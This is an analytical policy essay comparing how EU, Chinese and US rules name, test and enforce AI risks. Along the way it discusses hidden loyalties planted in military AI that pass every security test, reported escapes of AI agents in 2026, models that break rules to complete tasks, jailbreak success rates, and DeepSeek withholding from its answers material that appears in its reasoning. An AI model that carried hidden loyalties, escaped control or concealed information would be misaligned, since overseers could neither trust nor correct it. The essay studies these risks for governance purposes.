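Beijing can also cite Amodei's own proposals in support of its warnings about AI. In his January essay, he rejected mass surveillance and propaganda by a democracy against its own people but considered the same tools legitimate against autocracies. The Decoder quotes him as wanting democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chen Yixin's warning that hostile forces could use AI against China's political security is partly an excuse for censorship, but it also accurately describes what the head of a leading American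 AI company has recommended.

### Does concentrated power belong among the shared risks?

AI could help someone seize power in a democracy too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could do it. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into military robots so that they pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

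No one has yet carried out such a coup, so this remains an argument about future systems. But both sides of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon worried about part of this scenario. The Pentagon feared that a supplier could manipulate the AI inside its networks, and Anthropic feared what the government might do with an AI that never refuses.

Whether these dangers are shared concerns depends on who gains the power. The answers in the table are judgements based on the earlier test of whether opposite kinds of government would each want a rule for their own reasons.

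| Who gains power | Would an elected government want to prevent it? | Would a one-party state? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that hides a loyalty to itself in military AI | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| A general or minister who stages a coup with AI forces | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| A foreign state that uses AI to dominate others | Yes | Yes | Shared fear, but each side wants an exception for itself |
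| The government in office, once it no longer needs people who can refuse | Courts and voters would; the government might not | No | Not shared |

Dictators have to worry about coups by their own generals, so Beijing has as much reason as Washington to want to know whether a military AI secretly obeys someone else. The two governments differ over a ruler who openly uses AI so that he no longer has to depend on other people. Senior party officials might privately fear such a leader, but they lack the power to make a rule against this.

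Supporters of the fourth view are therefore right that AI-enabled repression could harm people everywhere, but that doesn't make it a shared concern. A concern is shared only if the governments involved want to prevent the harm, and here one of them would be causing it. Democracies can still act without Beijing's agreement, for example by restricting exports of surveillance technology or limiting how their own police use it.

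It should also affect what they offer to share. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend testing AI systems for hidden loyalties. Such tests seem a natural subject for cooperation, because every government fears that its weapons might secretly serve someone else. But a dictator can use the same test that finds a drone's hidden loyalty to a general to confirm that the drone will obey only him.

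## How far EU, Chinese and US rules name the same risks

If governments of every kind have their own reasons to fear certain harms, those harms should appear in the rules of governments that distrust each other. Two research teams checked this by reading official AI documents line by line. Both found considerable overlap, but they reached opposite results on privacy.

### Counting risks in AIR 2024

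*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) has the most detailed count. It covers eight government policies, of which five are Chinese (including the Interim Measures), two are from the EU (the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation) and one is American (President Biden's order of October 2023). It also covers 16 policies in which nine AI companies set out what users may not do with their models.

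The researchers went through every document by hand, noted each risk mentioned and merged entries that differed only in wording. This left 314 specific risks, which they grouped at three broader levels. For example, using AI to decide whether someone qualifies for a loan falls under automated decision-making, one of 45 groups. That group is part of "operational misuses", one of 16 larger groups. Those 16 are divided into four broad classes: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

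The total of 314 depends heavily on how the researchers counted. They multiplied ways of violating privacy by types of sensitive data, which gave 72 risks, and ways of discriminating by 20 protected characteristics, which gave another 60. Together these are 42 per cent of the list. If a law protected one more characteristic, this method would add three risks even if no one had identified a new danger.

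The comparison between governments therefore uses the 45 groups. EU and Chinese rules each name 23 of them. For the American order, the paper gives both 20 and 16. It also says that all three jurisdictions share seven groups, but then lists ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in heavily regulated industries, such as medicine and law
- unfair market practices
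- misrepresentation
- violations of specific types of rights
- unauthorised privacy violations
- types of sensitive data
- discriminatory activities
- other unlawful or criminal activities

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The three governments share 16 to 22 per cent of all 45 groups, and 30 to 43 per cent of those that Chinese rules name, depending on which number is right.

The overlap is modest, and most of it is ordinary consumer protection and commercial law. None of the ten groups is about weapons. The group closest to loss of control is unsafe autonomous operation, which would include leaving an AI system to run a power station unsupervised.

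AI models of the time often did little to avoid even the risks that all three governments named. A companion study, *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), turned the 314 risks into 5,694 test prompts and gave them to 22 models. Regulated advice and automated decisions were two of the three groups of requests that the models were least likely to refuse. When a prompt asked whether a fictional applicant should get a loan, most models gave a decision.

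### Risks that only one government named

AIR 2024 also found risks that appeared in only one jurisdiction's rules. The table's last column applies the three sorting questions from earlier.

| Named only by | Risk | Regime-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Disrupting social order, for example by subverting state power | Mostly |
| China | Harm to people's dignity, honour and reputation | No, unless officials use it to silence critics |
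| United States | Displacing or disempowering workers | No |
| EU | Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | No |

Only one of the four concerns named by a single government mainly protects a form of rule, so a concern that only one government names isn't necessarily regime-specific. Such differences can also disappear quickly. The Biden order warned against AI that worsens job quality, subjects workers to undue surveillance or disrupts the labour force. Eight months after President Trump rescinded it, TC260's Framework 2.0 warned of a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. Sheehan and Singer call this warning a marked upgrade on the first edition's brief and ambiguous remarks. If the researchers had repeated their count that autumn, they might have recorded displaced workers as a Chinese concern.

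Company policies show the effect of political rules more clearly. DeepSeek and Baidu, the only two companies in the sample that said they served mainland China, were also the only two to forbid users from disrupting social order. Their policies covered more than 90 per cent of the risk groups in the Interim Measures. They left out regulated advice and unsafe autonomous operation, which are both on the list shared by all three governments. Instead of addressing those risks, the companies told users to bear the risks of using the service.

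The democratic counterpart is the group of risks "deterring democratic participation", which includes misleading people about whether they may vote. Only OpenAI's 2024 policy covered this group, although most of the companies in the study are based in democracies. Chinese law requires companies to act on the state's political concerns, while American companies could largely decide for themselves whether to protect elections.

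### How alike the American and Chinese documents are

To find out which topics the US and Chinese governments could usefully discuss, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and marked 430 passages about risks or ways of governing them. They worked in the original languages and left out international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

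They judged how similarly both sides understood a risk, not only whether both named it. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but also differed in important ways, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability |
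| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

The two risks on which the rules overlap strongly are among the least political. NIST, the American standards agency, defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure". That definition could apply to a lift as well as a chatbot, and China's industry ministry uses the term in a similar way.

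China and the United States agreed less about remedies than about risks. Both wanted to use AI to improve safety and to bring companies, officials and academics together to discuss it. But they overlapped little on liability, disclosure and risk assessments. California's SB 53 showed the same gap between agreement on harms and agreement on remedies.

These grades are judgements. Two researchers graded each case separately and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, but they didn't calculate a formal measure of how often their separate grades matched. About a third of the passages come from companies, which don't speak for their governments.

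A bigger problem is that the Biden order, which is no longer in force, provides much of the American material in this study and all of it in AIR 2024, so neither study describes current federal policy. Some of the order's concerns remain, however. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for the government to evaluate advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

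### Chemical weapons as dangerous content

Siddiqui and colleagues rated the overlap on dangerous capabilities as moderate, although both countries named weapons and cyberattacks. The two countries described the danger of chemical weapons differently.

CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals in its tests of AI models and classified them under "content security" as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden order focused more on how much an AI system would add to what a weapon-maker could already find online, and whether the same system could help defenders.

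Testing for content means checking whether the model gives a forbidden answer, while testing for capability means checking whether a person gets further with the model than without it. A model that refuses every question naming a banned chemical might pass the first test but fail the second by helping with laboratory work that looks innocent.

Chinese experts were also aware of the American concern. A TC260 standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in early 2024, although a later draft dropped the reference. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) then treated the risk as one of capability rather than forbidden content, warning that AI could greatly reduce what non-experts need to know to design, make and use such weapons.

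### Why the two studies disagree about privacy

AIR 2024 lists two groups of privacy risks as shared. It also found that all three jurisdictions name the specific risks of unauthorised access to data, misuse of data and data breaches. Siddiqui and colleagues, by contrast, found weaker overlap on privacy than on any other risk. They don't explain this rating, because they discuss only topics with at least moderate overlap.

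The most likely explanation is that Siddiqui and colleagues measured something different. AIR 2024 records agreement when every government names a risk, whereas they could rate the overlap as weak if governments named the same risk but emphasised different things. They found one such difference in emphasis, with American documents giving more weight to privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for analysing data without exposing individuals.

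The choice of documents may have mattered too. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that they left out China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law. This omission would make China look less concerned about privacy than it is. But AIR 2024 also left out the law and still found agreement, so the omission can't be the whole explanation.

Neither study treats privacy from companies separately from privacy from the state. China's privacy law covers state bodies, but a state body needn't tell people it is handling their data if telling them would impede its official duties. A Chinese citizen and a German citizen might therefore have similar protection against a shopping app but very different protection against the police.

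How much governments seem to agree thus depends partly on how finely someone describes the risk:

| Risk | Broad description | Closer description |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | All three jurisdictions name leaks and misuse of personal data | American documents put more weight on privacy-enhancing technology |
| Chemical weapons | American and Chinese documents both name them | The Biden order looked at how much AI helps an attacker, and CAICT looked for forbidden content |
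| Discrimination | Both countries name ethnicity, sex and religion | The Chinese company Baichuan says its models may miss biases that matter outside China |
| Automated decisions | All three jurisdictions name them | All three still agree, naming bias, errors and lack of human oversight |

The last row is the most useful for finding shared concerns, because the agreement there extends to specific risks. AIR 2024 warns that governments may agree on broad groups of risks without agreeing on the specific risks within them. A claim that China and the West share most AI risks, or hardly any, therefore means little without the level of detail at which the risks were compared.

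### Loss of control in three editions of the Framework

Both studies use documents gathered before TC260 published the Framework's first edition in September 2024, so they don't include the Chinese texts that deal most directly with loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human oversight, and far more discussion of these risks in the United States.

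Framework 1.0 lists AI "attempting to seize control from humans" last among its risks. TC260 classified it as a future ethical risk and placed it directly after a warning about changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education.

The second edition gave it more prominence. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the first edition had two classes of risk, those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. Framework 2.0 added a third class for wider effects on society and the environment, and five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". A new appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control. According to Sheehan and Singer, the appendix called for people to keep the final decision, and the Framework suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

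By Framework 3.0, TC260 was treating some loss of control as a present danger. The text calls AI agents that behave uncontrollably a prominent risk. It lists models that break rules to complete a task among the technology's inherent faults, in the same section as invented answers. It still classes a complete escape from human control as a wider effect that might occur. The preface adds a newer worry, that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

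The list of harms that require prompt action also changed. The 2024 edition put national security first, followed by the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 edition puts the public's rights first and national security third, and adds human survival and development at the end. The addition is a clearer change than the new order, which is weak evidence about priorities because it may only run from smaller harms to larger ones.

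### Ideology in the same three documents

Political concerns remained as concern about uncontrollable AI grew. Framework 1.0 lists "ideological security" among the things AI-generated content can threaten, after citizens' lives and property and national security. Its item on "cognitive warfare" covers fake news and terrorist propaganda, but also interference in other countries' social systems and automated accounts that gain "agenda-setting power" online.

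Sheehan and Singer found that the party's focus on content was just as strong in the second edition. The third still lists cognitive warfare and illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. Over the three editions, TC260 said more about loss of control but kept the political items.

OhmyNews says Framework 3.0 contains several other concerns that American documents lack, including "information cocoons" (in which people see only content that suits their tastes), the loss of cultural diversity, and limits on carbon emissions. Europeans have similar concerns, so these look peculiarly Chinese only in comparison with the United States. Europeans argue about filter bubbles, French governments have protected national culture for decades, and the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document energy use.

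Framework 1.0 listed safeguarding national sovereignty among its opening principles. The principles of Framework 3.0 leave it out, but OhmyNews reports that an appendix includes respect for sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Like the clause on export controls, this concern with sovereignty reflects China's rivalry with the United States. A small democracy that buys AI from both countries might want the same right.

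Some of the wording that Chinese and foreign documents share is deliberate. Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor who explained Framework 2.0 for the CAC, said in China Daily that the framework further aligned China with international norms and responded to "consensus concepts" such as trustworthy AI. If Chinese experts adopt foreign terms on purpose, a shared phrase doesn't prove that each government arrived at the concern independently.

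Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, which suggests it isn't mainly for show. TC260 released the second edition at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though China was about to present another AI initiative at the United Nations. Four months after the first edition, the committee had also drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry out the Framework.

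### A think tank's low ranking for loss of control

In November 2025 the Chinese think tank CAICT published a report that ranked AI risks and gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT based the ranking on how severe and how likely each harm was, and on how mature the technology was. It judged that loss of control would be extremely severe but was unlikely in the near term. Leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they were less severe but much more likely.

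That reasoning does not depend on one-party rule. An American agency that gave the same weight to near-term likelihood could have reached the same ranking. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a similar assessment of the near term.

The ranking may also be out of date, since it predates the escapes of OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

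CAICT's comparison of safety tests found a difference that is harder to explain without politics. Chinese and foreign testers used similar methods, but foreign tests tended to focus on the most advanced dangers and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focused more on whether models complied with China's laws, policies and values.

### The EU Code's four systemic risks

The EU Code of Practice requires signatories that make the most capable general-purpose models to always assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

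| Risk in the EU Code | China's Framework | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | In the first edition; more detail in the second | Biden order; SB 53 |
| Loss of control | In all three editions | Biden order; SB 53 |
| Cyberattacks | In the first edition; a section of its own in the third | Biden order; SB 53 |
| Harmful manipulation | As cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security | In some companies' safety policies, but not among the dangerous capabilities in the Biden order or SB 53 |

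The first three risks are good candidates for shared concerns. The EU, China and the US have all named them, and none of the descriptions depends on who governs. The wording still differs, for example on chemical weapons, but a Chinese and a European engineer could discuss any of these risks without bringing in politics.

It is much harder for the EU and China to agree on what counts as manipulation. If an AI system convinced millions of Europeans that their polling stations had closed, that would be harmful manipulation under the EU Code. If an AI system convinced millions of Chinese people that they should have competitive elections, officials in Beijing could call it a threat to ideological security. The same broad label fits both systems because both change what a large population believes, but the first deceives voters, while the second might only be making a good argument.

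Persuasion is a less prominent concern in American documents than in the EU Code. Siddiqui and colleagues found it in OpenAI's safety framework and other company documents, but not among the risks in the Biden order. In China they found little discussion of persuasion as a dangerous capability. They note, however, that Chinese rules have long singled out algorithms that can mobilise the public, so the state may already be worried about mass persuasion by AI but describe it in different terms.

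Together with AIR 2024, this suggests that governments agree most on everyday harms to customers and citizens, such as biased decisions and data leaks, and on a few potential catastrophes. They differ most on AI that influences public opinion.

### Chinese or authoritarian?

Both studies compare Chinese documents only with those of countries that were democracies at the time, apart from the EU's rules, which also apply in Hungary. The studies therefore can't show why a concern appears only in the Chinese documents. It may come from authoritarian rule in general, the Communist Party in particular, China's large AI industry, or the habits of one powerful regulator.

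Democracies also differ from each other. According to OhmyNews, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, centres on where people use AI and covers ten areas, including energy, hiring and lending. The American debate focuses more on how powerful a model is, and China's Framework on what the AI does. If two democracies can differ this much in their rules, a difference between the US and China need not come from their political systems.

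The rules of other authoritarian states offer a rough check. Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, looks more like the EU's than China's, even though Vietnam is also a one-party communist state. It sorts AI systems by risk and forbids people to obstruct human oversight. It also bans AI that exploits the weaknesses of vulnerable groups such as children and older people, a concern that AIR 2024 found only in the EU. Its most political ban covers fake content that could seriously harm national security or social order, which is narrower than Article 4 of China's Interim Measures, under which truthful answers can also be subversive.

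Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law already banned online propaganda against the state, and such a ban can apply to a chatbot's criticism of the party without mentioning AI. A researcher who read only Vietnam's AI law would therefore greatly underestimate the government's concern with political speech.

The AI law of Kazakhstan, an electoral autocracy, came into force in January 2026. Several of its bans closely resemble those in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, including the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring. The law also forbids AI systems from producing anything that other laws prohibit. This clause doesn't mention politics, but it can restrict political speech because Kazakhstan's criminal code punishes insults to the president.

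Russia long relied on strategy papers and voluntary commitments instead of a general AI law. A code of ethics that Russian companies and institutions began signing in 2021 recommends that developers work together to identify threats from "strong" AI, meaning systems with broad, humanlike abilities, and that the state control the use of such systems. The political concern is easier to find in speeches, which do not set rules. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin complained that Western AI models ignored Russian culture and called foreign dominance of the technology unacceptable. His complaint resembles Chinese officials' warnings about "values infiltration".

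China, Russia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan all protect their rulers from criticism, so that concern seems to come with authoritarian rule. Writing this protection into AI rules, through a duty to uphold socialist values, seems more specific to China. China may have done this first because its companies were building chatbots for hundreds of millions of people, while Kazakhstan could rely on general speech laws. Concern about human control of AI, by contrast, appears in Vietnam's law and Russia's code as well as in Chinese, European and American documents.

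This check is limited because Vietnam and Kazakhstan both want foreign investment and may have borrowed European wording to attract it. If so, the similarity is weak evidence of what their governments fear. Both laws are also less than a year old. Better evidence of Vietnamese officials' priorities than the text of the law will be how they respond when a company's AI first cheats elderly customers, or when a chatbot first criticises the party.

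## What is binding, tested and enforced

A government can name a risk in an official document without committing to do anything about it. Making a duty compulsory, checking that companies comply and punishing those that don't all take more commitment, so these steps are better evidence of a government's priorities. The table compares them for two groups of concerns: what AI may tell the public, and the severe risks that Chinese, European and American documents all name (weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control).

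| | What is compulsory | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, content | Safety assessment and filing before launch; removal of banned content afterwards | CAC, its local offices, police | Removal or suspension of the service, fines |
| China, severe risks | General cybersecurity duties; no dedicated test for weapons or loss of control | Mostly the developer | None specific to these risks |
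| EU, content | Large platforms must assess and reduce risks | European Commission, national regulators | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, severe risks | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US, content | Neutrality terms for federal suppliers | The agency that buys the model | Loss of the contract |
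| US, severe risks | In California, a published safety framework and incident reports | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

Of the three, only China makes a company pass a general safety assessment before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

### From finished model to filing number

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Before launch, it must file with the CAC:

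1. The company assesses its training data, model and safety measures, or hires an outside assessor. It marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence.
2. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report.
3. The company submits its application through the local cyberspace office.
4. Officials review the application and may test the model themselves.
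5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

The first two steps come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. Failing a requirement does not always disqualify a company. The company can explain that a different measure works equally well, or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later, and officials then decide whether that is good enough.

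China's filing process for AI models works much like licensing in practice, and the reviews can be demanding. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that a team from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had audited a Hangzhou company's model in its conference room. The company failed the first time for reasons it didn't fully understand, and needed months of adjustments to pass.

An app that only connects to someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration with the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Digital Policy Alert put the number of filed services at 302 at the end of 2024. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures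 are not counts of models or companies. The Administration's notice leaves out rejected applications, so it doesn't show how hard the assessment is to pass.

### The 31 risks and the pass marks

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and keeps the same list. CSET translated the new standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

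| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, sex, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, harm to health | 20 |
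| Failings in sensitive services such as medical advice | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers | 20 |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out these risks. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. People check one sample and software checks another.

Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The company draws at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions from the first bank, which covers the first two groups of risks. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those from the second, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and heroes. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in a way the authorities accept.

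Most of the 31 risks would concern any government, but the standard has stricter keyword requirements for some than for others. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each risk in the second. The standard sets no minimum number of keywords for privacy or trade secrets.

The pass marks are also looser than they look, because they apply to all the risks together. If a company used the minimum numbers of questions, those about subversion would make up 2.5 per cent of the main bank and 4 per cent of the refusal bank, so a model that failed all of them could still pass both tests. No sensible company would submit such a model, so officials probably enforce political control more through their own judgement than through the published percentages.

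The legal status of these figures is also unclear. A standards catalogue, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists the successor as a recommended standard. Of these figures, only the 90 per cent pass mark is in the standard's main text, while the refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix "for reference". But the standard's introduction says that it supports filing, and SESEC describes the 2024 version as setting a clear standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. A company that needs a filing number therefore has little reason to risk departing from the standard.

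The assessment barely covers severe risks. Chapter 4 of the 2024 version included a warning about weapons, malware and AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but companies had to assess themselves only against chapters 5 to 8. The main text of the 2025 version omits the warning. A request for a nerve gas recipe might still count as illegal content, but no item on the list covers a model that evades human control.

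### Enforcement after launch

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI misuse. In the first phase, the authorities removed more than 14,000 AI products, deleted over 6 million items and suspended over 26,000 accounts, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). Their targets included unfiled models and weak content filters. They also took down nine open-source datasets, so the campaign covered training data as well as chatbot output.

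Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on the campaign again in September, saying that authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Most of these are shared concerns, and the CAC's published examples included face-swapping accounts and sexually explicit AI characters. However, the totals aren't broken down by subject, so they don't show how much political speech the authorities removed as "false information".

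Another regulator campaigned more openly to protect an official version of culture and history. In May 2026 video platforms removed over 8,000 AI-altered clips on the broadcasting authority's instructions, according to Global Times' *China cracks down on distorted AI edits of classic videos* (2026). The authority told them to look for distortions of revolutionary themes, heroic figures and literary classics. One clip turned Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of an eighteenth-century novel, into a violent fighter.

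### What China requires on severe risks

Framework 3.0 covers severe risks in far more detail than the filing standard, but it is only guidance. It recommends that developers check safety during training. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to watch that training. The Interim Measures let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but only at companies that serve the public.

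Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, said China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). By contrast, companies are supposed to update their content test questions every month.

Rules for AI agents are developing faster. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, The Straits Times reported. The title of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) suggests that the policy also aims to promote agents as products. Policies of this kind set directions for ministries and industry, and usually leave penalties to other rules. In July, TC260 issued a non-mandatory guide to deploying agents,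 and in September it issued a draft guide to developing them, which is also non-mandatory.

In July 2026, however, China's standards authority approved the drafting of a mandatory standard on basic safety requirements for agents. The state-owned company China Mobile is among the lead drafters. People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026), an industry newspaper, explained that risk had spread from AI's outputs to its actions, such as misusing tools or exceeding its permissions. The standard is meant to give regulators a legal basis for testing agents and deciding which may enter the market.

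If that happens, China will have a binding test for part of what other countries call loss of control. But the standard covers only agents offered to the public, so it would not apply to an agent that escaped from a laboratory before release.

### Europe's new powers

The EU has the most complete binding rules on severe risks but the shortest record of enforcing them. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

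As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers, but four months is too short a time to conclude much from that. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years after opening its case against X to impose the fine described earlier.

European regulators have also acted on content first. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the same Act into X's use of the chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images of real people. Europe's earlier action on content suggests that regulators act sooner on harms with visible victims. It is not a sign that Europe protects its rulers, because preventing such images is a shared concern.

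### American enforcement, with and without a law

California's SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises. Large developers must write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if they don't publish or follow them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Bad publicity may deter these companies more than the penalty, which is tiny compared with the billions they spend on computing.

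In February 2026, in the first public dispute over a framework, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only in circumstances that the release didn't meet. The dispute depended heavily on the framework's wording, which gives companies a reason to write vaguer commitments, since they could lose a case over a strict one.

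The federal government has acted far more forcefully, though it has much less law to draw on. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) explains that the department did so because of the models' hacking capabilities. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

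Under the voluntary framework in that month's executive order, the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article calls the framework a de facto licensing system. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies may not feel free to decline after seeing a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks.

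This argument seems right about the pressure, but the system lacks most of what makes a licence predictable. Companies can't look up the pass mark, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The American government has shown that it can stop a model without publishing any test questions, whereas China's filing standard specifies the number of questions.

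### What the models refuse to say

Chinese content rules are visible in how models behave. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models answered, they tended to write less and make more errors, such as calling Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist.

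DeepSeek's refusal rate of 36 per cent doesn't mean that it broke the 5 per cent limit. Pan and Xu chose sensitive questions, and a Chinese company would put many of them in the bank of questions that its model must refuse.

Censored training data could also produce some of these results without deliberate tuning. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese-language Wikipedia. Even ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more in Chinese than in English. But Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models were also more restrictive when questioned in English, for which uncensored text is plentiful. This suggests that developers also made deliberate choices.

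Censorship is easiest to count when a model refuses to answer, and harder to notice when it leaves information out. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. Material about government accountability and public mobilisation sometimes appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a user who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

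### What they agree to do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI also sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

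The result fits Alibaba's account of its safety work, most of which went into complying with Chinese rules. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and American models differ a great deal from one another, which complicates the national comparison. In an earlier test by the technology company Cisco, attacks succeeded with all 50 harmful prompts against DeepSeek's R1, but also with 96 per cent against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. No American law required the good results in CAISI's test, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so company policy and fear of scandal must explain much of the difference.

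Those models are also old by now. Concordia AI has more recent evidence from its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tests leading models from several countries for misuse and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold. The indices combine a model's capabilities with the strength of its safeguards, so they can rise because models become more capable even if their safeguards stay the same.

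CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated think tank, tested coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. China evidently has people who can run such tests, but a company doesn't need to pass them to get a filing number.

### How content rules travel with a download

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. China's rules don't bind a company in Brazil that does this, but the model it downloads still carries some of the rules' effects.

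Under a technical note in the 2025 standard, the 90 per cent pass mark applies to what the model produces directly, before any other software processes it. A filter that deletes bad answers on a company's website therefore doesn't change the score, so the company has to train acceptable behaviour into the model itself. That training stays in the model when someone downloads it outside China, even though the website's filter no longer applies.

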